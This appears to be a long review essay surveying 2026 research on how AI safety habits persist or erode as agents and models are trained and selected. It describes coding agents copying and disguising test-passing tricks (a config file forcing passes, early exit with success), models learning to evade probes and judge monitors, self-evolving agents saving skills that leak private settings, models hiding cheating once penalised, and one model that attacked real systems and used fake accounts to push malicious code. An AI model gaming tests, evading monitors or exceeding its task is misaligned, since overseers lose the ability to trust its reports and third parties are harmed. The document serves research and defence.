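The single agent could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, losing 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, losing 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

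Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to use the tool, then showed it up to five easy problems before testing it on hard ones. With one training method, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the trained model ended up worse on both measures.

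This experiment tests whether a trained habit lasts, with tool use only as a stand-in for safety. The model skipped the tool on easy problems, where that was usually sensible, but wrongly kept skipping it on hard ones. An agent could lose a safety habit the same way if it practised mostly on tasks that didn't need the precaution.

In the group setting, eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept their capital unchanged. All agents then saw everyone's choices and results. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. The samples were probably small, because these rates match 43, 32 and 20 decisions out of 56, and eight agents would make 56 decisions in the study's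 seven games.

Collusion increased again over the next three rounds when it needed only two or four agents. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged agents from trying it. So the same learning process can teach agents to follow the rules if breaking them reliably fails. The agents in both settings learned from a growing record in their prompts. None left descendants, and even the agents that lost capital kept playing.

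### A cheat that outlived the agent that learned it

Imitation can also spread reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues trained two small models to cheat, then studied whether other models copied them.

The models first trained on synthetic documents that explained how coding tests work and how programs can fool them, and that described such tricks as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, the models spent 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an evaluator that the tricks could fool. One source agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a configuration file that changed failed tests to passes. The other, based on Gemma 3 12B, mostly ended the test process early with a success signal. Models that received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning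 transmitted almost no hacks.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack if a detector found a known trick in its code and the submission passed the normal evaluator but failed a stricter one that the tricks do not work on. They needed both conditions because code can contain a trick that makes no difference, and a program can fail the stricter evaluator for unrelated reasons. People checked 400 confirmed hacks and agreed with every label. But the detector looks for only three tricks, so the results leave out other cheating, such as memorized answers.

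In the copying experiment, an honest coder saw three, five or ten of a source agent's submissions to other problems, described as having passed the tests, and then solved a new problem. After seeing ten examples of the configuration-file trick, GPT-5.5 copied it in 0.4% of its submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 84.9%. Most of the smaller open models stayed near zero, perhaps because they couldn't implement the trick.

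Testing a model on a single attempt can understate its tendency to hack. When Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the test errors and allowed it further attempts, it produced a hack in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed. Hacking also spread through written plans. When the Qwen source agent planned the work and an honest Llama 3.3 70B wrote the code, with both revising after failures, 40.9% of problems led to at least one hack, compared with none when the planner was honest.

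Hu and colleagues then formed chains of six coders, all based on the same honest model. The first coder saw the source agent's work, while each later coder instead saw passing submissions from the one before. Across the full set of problems, correct solutions generally replaced the hacks. But on problems that the model usually failed, hacking persisted in several chains, and the early-exit trick became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

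The trick also changed over time. The original source usually submitted only the exit command. Later coders placed it inside normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. A judge model rated these comments as increasingly persuasive. The table shows the percentage of submissions in which models copied each version after seeing ten examples.

| Model | Configuration file | Early exit, original source | Early exit, after six coders |
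|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The code evolved even though no coder's weights changed and no agent reproduced. Each coder wrote variations on the code it had seen, only passing submissions moved on, and coders copied some versions more readily than others. The versions that spread were better disguised, as with the weeds in the rice paddies, but here a language model wrote the disguise, and it developed in only a few steps.

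### When a copied hack grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for a rare hack to spread. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions that one coder leaves for the next, and suppose the next coder looks at k of them. If hacks are rare, the chance of seeing one is about kx. The coder then writes a hack with probability θ₁, so about kxθ₁ of its attempts are hacks. Without a hack in view, it passes the tests with probability u₀. Dividing the two gives the next share:

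next share ≈ R × x, where R = k × θ₁ ÷ u₀

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and declines if it is below 1. Suppose a coder looks at five submissions and, when one of them is a hack, copies it 10% of the time. If the coder can pass 80% of problems without hacking, R is about 0.6. If it can pass only 20%, R is 2.5, and a 2% share of hacks grows to about 5% at the next step. The hack spreads more easily on harder problems because fewer honest solutions compete with it.

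The theorem assumes that coders never hack without an example and that their response to an example stays the same. It also applies only to rare hacks, since a hack with R below 1 can still spread if it is already common. Because the code changed along the chains, Hu and colleagues estimated R separately for hacks with and without a written justification. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 with a justification (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and below 1 without one.

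One experiment tested how honest solutions affect hacking by adding correct submissions to the candidates that each coder could pass on. According to the theorem, hacking should decline once these made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew when none were added, persisted when they made up 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains were free of confirmed hacks by the time they reached the third coder.

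Honest work also reduced hacking when a model combined four candidate solutions, one of them from a source agent whose submission had passed. The final answer was a hack in up to 43% of cases, depending on the model, when no honest coder had passed, but in less than 1% when at least one had. However, some models that assigned work to coders favoured the cheating agent over an honest version of the same model, apparently because the cheating agent's pass record looked good. In an evolving system, that preference would give the cheating agent more descendants.

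### What code review prevented and cost

Hu and colleagues tested code review with the Qwen source agent as planner and honest models as coders. Every coder hacked less when asked to review its own work, but most still produced some hacks. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks, though most reviewers accepted more of them when told that all tests had passed.

When reviewers could send work back with comments, they all reduced the number of hacks in the final submissions, several of them to zero or nearly zero. However, these strict reviewers also rejected some correct solutions, and each rejection sent the work back for up to four more attempts.

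We can use the theorem to estimate how good a reviewer would need to be in a chain of coders, though the experiment didn't test this. Adding a reviewer multiplies R by the proportion of hacks it accepts, divided by the proportion of other passing work it accepts. If R is 3.4 and the reviewer accepts 90% of the other work, it must catch about 74% of hacks to stop them spreading. This is the earlier detection threshold, adjusted for false alarms, with R in place of 1 + g. At the top of the confidence interval for R, the reviewer would have to catch about 86%.

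### Accepted and rejected shortcuts

The cheats in those experiments came from models trained to produce them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used ordinary released models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

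When agents worked in teams and could read one another's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the problems where someone had already cheated may also have been easier to cheat on. In a fairer comparison, planting one accepted cheat in the records raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was high partly because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working by themselves to cheat.

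Rejection is an incomplete safety pressure because a rejected cheat can still spread if other agents can read its code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop this spread.

The timing of warnings also mattered. When a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted.

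Seeing an accepted cheat affected later work more when the same conversation continued than when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. With notes alone, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

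Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied the configuration-file trick more often than any other model when Hu and colleagues showed it ten examples. The tasks also differed, so these results don't directly measure improvement between versions. Vaid's automatic check had an effect similar to selection by marking which code was worth copying, although Vaid did not select agents over generations either.

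### Unsafe procedures saved as skills

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should follow the same influence through successive updates instead of examining each part of the agent separately. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are procedures that many agents write from successful work and use later.

In one example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as the standard set-up. Much later, another user asks for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks the settings again.

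Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent updated its skills after each block. After six updates, the agent faced three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

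In two combinations that the researchers examined more closely, the average rate of harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. Across all the combinations, replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones reduced the average from 13.1% to 1.5%. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who tested agents on harmful requests. Harmless experience can make an agent more willing to follow a harmful request without leading it to cause harm when the request is innocent.

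Each sequence had one agent with one changing library, so no agents competed. Skill learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A developer who chose between methods by task success alone could still easily keep an unsafe one.

### Attempts to keep agents safe as they learn

Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, a language model looks for unsafe steps, and a second component can only delete or narrow them. Later, the system ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those linked to harm. These repairs change what the agent inherits. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repair only if the skill still works on a set of harmless tasks.

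The table gives results for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two skill-learning methods. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security add-ons. The "usefulness only" version has the same controls as SafeEvolve but receives no safety signals.

| Safeguard | Harm in the new session (%) | Harmless tasks completed in the new session (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 8.0 | 72.0 |
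| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm but completed considerably fewer tasks. Each percentage is based on 150 tasks, and SafeEvolve had six harmful outcomes to SecureClaw's seven, while SecureClaw completed 19 percentage points more of the harmless tasks. SecureClaw also did slightly better than SafeEvolve-UP on both measures. The version without safety signals achieved about three-quarters of SafeEvolve's reduction in harm, so much of the benefit may come from maintaining the library more carefully.

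None of these safeguards made the agent much better at resisting malicious requests. During learning, it carried out 70.4% of the malicious tasks without a safeguard and 66.0% with SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve mainly stopped the agent from repeating the harm later.

An unrelated system with the same name, described in *SafeEvolve* (2026), develops safety skills while training the model. Its library grew from 26 to 47 skills, with some updates accepted and others rejected. General safety skills alone made attacks less successful, but the agent also completed less of its ordinary work. Retrieving task-specific skills restored the balance between safety and ordinary work. The library's growth shows that the system kept accepting updates as useful, which is weaker evidence that safety persists than repeated safety tests would be.

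*SHE* (2026) instead evolves the safety rules in an agent's harness. It examines records of the agent's actions, changes the relevant rule, and checks the change for safety and usefulness. In one example, the evolved rules let an agent recommend software and direct users to official stores, but blocked it from installing anything or claiming that it had. The rules made attacks less successful on AgentHarm, a benchmark not used to evolve them, and also worked with other models. These results are better evidence of general safety than a gain on the tasks used for learning, but they don't show whether the rules would survive further adaptation aimed only at task success.

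### How long the gains have lasted

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) gives the clearest record of safety improving over time. Its agent carries out simulated physical tasks and learns when to deal with hazards. Every 20 episodes, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on the same 90 separate episodes. It completed 20.0% of them safely at the start and 42.2% after 60 episodes of learning. At first the agent was overcautious, for instance turning off a tap before it had filled a cup, but it learned to wait until the task allowed it. Safety was part of the agent's learning signal throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen if later rounds rewarded task success alone.

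SafeEvolve's result covers six updates. The skill library then stayed fixed during the three tasks of the new session, so those tasks show that the agent could reuse its skills more safely but don't test whether its safety would survive more learning. The studies that found safety losses ran longer, over 200 training steps for Shao and colleagues and more than 800 steps of experience for Zhao and colleagues.

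These studies support a gain lasting about 60 episodes while the safeguard is active, but give no figure for how long it would last once the safeguard is turned off. In Avida, unused abilities sometimes survived because useful code depended on them, but nobody has shown that AI agents' safety habits are protected in the same way.

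## Penalties on cheating in language-model training and release

The agents in those studies mostly adapted by changing what they stored or read. Developers also change the language model itself, usually through reinforcement learning, and can penalize cheating during that training. In some experiments this brought cheating close to zero, but in others the model kept cheating and learned within a few hundred training steps to do it in ways the checks missed.

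### How reinforcement learning resembles selection

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every training step.

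The replicator update describes an idealized version of this if types of agent are replaced with kinds of answer. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers, and a cheating answer scores 3.5 points while an honest one scores 1.55 on average. The mean score across all answers is about 1.75, so one update would raise the share of cheating answers to 0.1 × 3.5 ÷ 1.75, or 20%. Real training shifts the share in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

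However, reinforcement learning updates one model rather than selecting among a population of agents. The same weights produce every answer, so training on one problem also affects how the model handles others. An evolving archive can keep honest lineages alongside cheating ones. If a single model learns to cheat, developers have no honest version to fall back on unless they saved an earlier copy.

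Punishment also works differently, because a reward can fall below zero. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, an answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to spread, which gives 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. With a 3-point penalty and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the averages become:

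cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work then scores higher. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, cheating scores 1.4 and honest work 0.65. But doubling the penalty to 6 points puts honest work ahead again, at −0.25 compared with −0.7 for cheating. So a harsher penalty can in principle make up for a weak monitor, while rejection in an evolving population can't. At 50% accuracy no penalty helps, because it falls equally on cheating and honest work.

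These experiments are therefore good evidence about which kinds of cheating a flawed check favours, but weaker evidence about how long a population would keep an exploit or whether an archived agent would bring it back. They also involve far more trial and error than current evolutionary searches. Each coding run made 102,400 attempts (400 steps of 256 answers), while the Darwin Gödel Machine's search for agents that didn't fabricate tool use lasted 150 rounds. An evolving system might take longer to find the same weaknesses, unless its language model can work them out in advance.

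### When the model learned to get past the monitor

The coding problems had a loophole that let the model pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark with the same model and loophole, reports that the model learned to cheat in every run without a monitor, usually within 80 to 100 steps.

Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor: a larger language model that judged each answer, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training problems in a different order. Under a simple penalty, most runs still ended in cheating, and the models solved fewer problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole.

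The pattern of the monitors' errors mattered more than their average accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating every time.

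The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first settled on forms of cheating that the probe had never recognized. Once cheating was common, the model's internal activity also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The judge used for the penalty lost accuracy too, and its failures carried over to judges that had played no part in training. In three runs, its accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge kept out of training is therefore not necessarily an independent check.

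*hacktrace* (2026) had a better result with a detector kept in reserve. When a crude detector based on word frequencies supplied the penalty, cheating declined at first, then rose to 46% of the answers that passed. The crude detector missed almost all of these cheats, but the reserve detector, which had not influenced training, flagged 96% of them. The two detectors work on different principles. The reserve judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment were all language models with the same instructions, so they may have shared weaknesses that these detectors did not.

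### What made penalties more effective

The quality of the detector mattered most in *hacktrace*. When its own detector supplied the penalty, cheating fell to 0.0% late in training and the model passed 21.3% of problems honestly. With a penalty based on self-reports, cheating was at 50.9% and the model passed 12.5% honestly. However, *hacktrace*'s detector did worse than the self-reports when the penalty was half as large.

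Wong and colleagues also found that better judges helped. They compared four language models as judges. All four had scored about the same on a fixed set of examples before training, so that test would not have shown which one to choose. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training and tended to allow less cheating. Models trained under the judge GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B.

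They also built a probe from examples of the actual cheat, taken from three unmonitored runs. It kept cheating from taking hold when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those runs the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe looked for about as much as it had with the ordinary probe. A developer who tracked only the rate of cheating would not have noticed that the probe was getting weaker.

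The model kept cheating despite small or infrequent penalties. Larger penalties reduced cheating, but with the heaviest, which was scaled to the monitor's score, the model stopped producing correct answers in 40% of runs and learned mainly to lower that score. The arithmetic above leaves out this outcome because it assumes that a model can only cheat or do honest work.

A developer can also drop flagged answers from training, which is the closest equivalent of rejection. When a probe flagged the answers, dropping them prevented the shift in internal activity, probably because a dropped answer doesn't push the model away from anything. Runs could still end in kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. When judges flagged the answers, dropping them had no advantage over penalizing them. *Steering RL Training* found that penalties reduced cheating more than dropping answers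 did, but when the monitor was inaccurate, penalties also damaged coding ability more.

Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run ended in cheating when the untrained model could solve about 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. This fits the threshold formula, in which the gain from cheating depends on how well honest work does.

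Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes on two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved monitors reduced this flattery by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, a model writing biographies could score well by inventing facts. A better judge reduced this by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68% of false biographies in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. No method fully removed cheating without reducing performance somewhat, and all the results come from one small model with loopholes the researchers already knew about.

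### Penalties that fall on admissions

Some monitors detect cheating by reading what the model writes about its own work. If training penalizes the cheating they detect, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by no longer admitting it. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the model's written reasoning. Penalizing the reward hacking that the monitor found could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the hacking.

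Models that cheat often say so. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test and estimated that about half of the agents that cheated still told the user about the fault. If developers penalized every such report, models might stop reporting but continue to cheat, and developers would lose useful evidence.

OpenAI tried the opposite approach with a version of GPT-5, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. After some answers, the researchers asked the model for a confession that listed the instructions it should have followed and how well it had followed them. They rewarded the confession only for being complete and accurate, so an honest account of a broken rule could still earn the full reward. An evolving system could copy this by scoring an agent's report separately from its work, but the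 scorer would still need a way to find out what the agent had done.

### Cheating that changes other behaviour

A model uses the same weights for every task, so learning to cheat on one can change its behaviour on others. Training for better reasoning seems to have the side effect of making models exploit flaws in their instructions more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models do this in eight settings, and compared four pairs of open models with and without reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%.

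A more serious possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that reward hacking can cause it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) looked for the same effect outside a company's own training process, and the "(Some)" in its title suggests a partial result.

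In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack programming tests became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive. But the version that hacked scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. Reward hacking evidently doesn't always lead to general misconduct, and a single broad test can miss a narrower change.

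One proposed countermeasure, "inoculation prompting", allows or requests the exploit in the training instructions, so that using it isn't disobedience. The hope is that the model then won't learn to break rules in general. *Steering RL Training* tested only whether the method kept a model from learning to hack. It found modest protection that varied a lot between runs and came with some loss of performance.

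### Release decisions as selection among models

Developers also select between whole models when deciding which to release. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without help, so the company gave up a real gain in ability.

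This is rejection, but it doesn't necessarily end a lineage, because a developer can still train later models on a shelved model's output or start from its weights. The effect of rejection also depends on what the tests catch. Suppose that of a developer's ten candidate models, six behave well, three misbehave openly in tests, and one misbehaves only when it doesn't recognize a test. Rejecting the three leaves seven, so the share of unsafe models falls from 40% to 14%, while the share that hide their misbehaviour rises from 10% to 14%. The released models are safer on average, but the tests can't detect the unsafe one among them.

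Ozer and colleagues tracked cheating across 44 released versions from six model families. Each version attempted 20 small programming tasks three times, under different kinds of pressure. One of the five tests in each task contradicted the written specification, so only an agent that broke the rules could pass all five. The table compares a version released between April and July 2026 with the latest one tested.

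| Family | Earlier version | Cheated (%) | Latest version tested | Cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80 | Haiku 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 |
| Gemini | 3.6 Flash | 100 | 4 Argon | 13 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7 Plus | 68 | Qwen3.8 Max | 17 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 67 | V4.1 Flash | 43 |
| Kimi | K3 | 95 | K3.1 Pro | 90 |

Rates stayed between 73% and 77% in each half-year until mid-2026, then fell to an average of 45%. The average fell because new versions replaced old ones, as it does when selection changes a population, and not because any model changed its behaviour. Understanding of the task doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all the agents, honest or not, wrote code that passed the four correct tests.

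Predicting that each model would cheat at the same rate as the previous version in its family gave an average error of 18 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol never cheated in its 60 attempts, yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which has the same version number. Sol's result is also compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 5%, which would still mean many cases in a widely used model.

The study includes only models that companies released and still offered, so it can't show how much of the decline came from rejecting bad candidates and how much from better training. Researchers could separate the two only if developers published results for the models they shelved, much as Gong and colleagues' measure of selection requires the scores of rejected agents. Ozer and colleagues also warn that newer models may be better at recognizing tests, which could explain some of the decline.

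### Whether newer models improved or recognized the test

The same doubt applies to a more serious case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models could attack a simulated computer network. The tests had real internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the maintainer never approved it.

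AISI then replayed the situation in simulation with several models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

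On the first reading, training changed how the models treat other people's systems, and they would show the same restraint in real use. On the second, the models behave well because they expect someone to grade them. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, where a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Selection could favour such a model for the same reason it favoured Ofria's organisms, which behaved differently in the test environment.

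Mythos 5's behaviour complicates the second reading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. If recognizing a test makes the newer models hold back, they must respond to it in the opposite way from Mythos 5.

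A model's stated beliefs are also a poor guide to why it acts. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Its claims to be in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. Likewise, a newer model's remark that it is being tested may have little to do with why it holds back. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

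A third possibility is that newer models attack less in this scenario but still have comparable failures elsewhere. AISI chose the scenario because Mythos 5 had failed in it. Anthropic cautions in its own audits that scenarios often contain details tailored to the models under study, so another model's lower rate may partly mean that nobody has found the version of the scenario in which it would fail.

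To find out whether recognizing a test makes a model less likely to attack, researchers would need to vary the clues that it is being tested. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not be enough, because the two sets may differ in other ways. Researchers could run the same scenario with more and less realistic details, check separately how well each model can tell it from real use, and see whether attacks increase as recognition falls. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) does part of this by measuring both whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company and how well they can distinguish evaluation from deployment.

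If a newer model stayed restrained when it could no longer tell the test from real use, that would be strong evidence of real improvement. If its attack rate rose towards that of Mythos 5, recognition of the test would be the better explanation for its earlier restraint. Anthropic could also compare copies of one model with and without the relevant safety training. If both recognized the test equally often but only one attacked, recognition alone couldn't explain the difference. Records of real use would be the most direct evidence, but attacks may be so rare there that even a large difference between models would take a long time to show.
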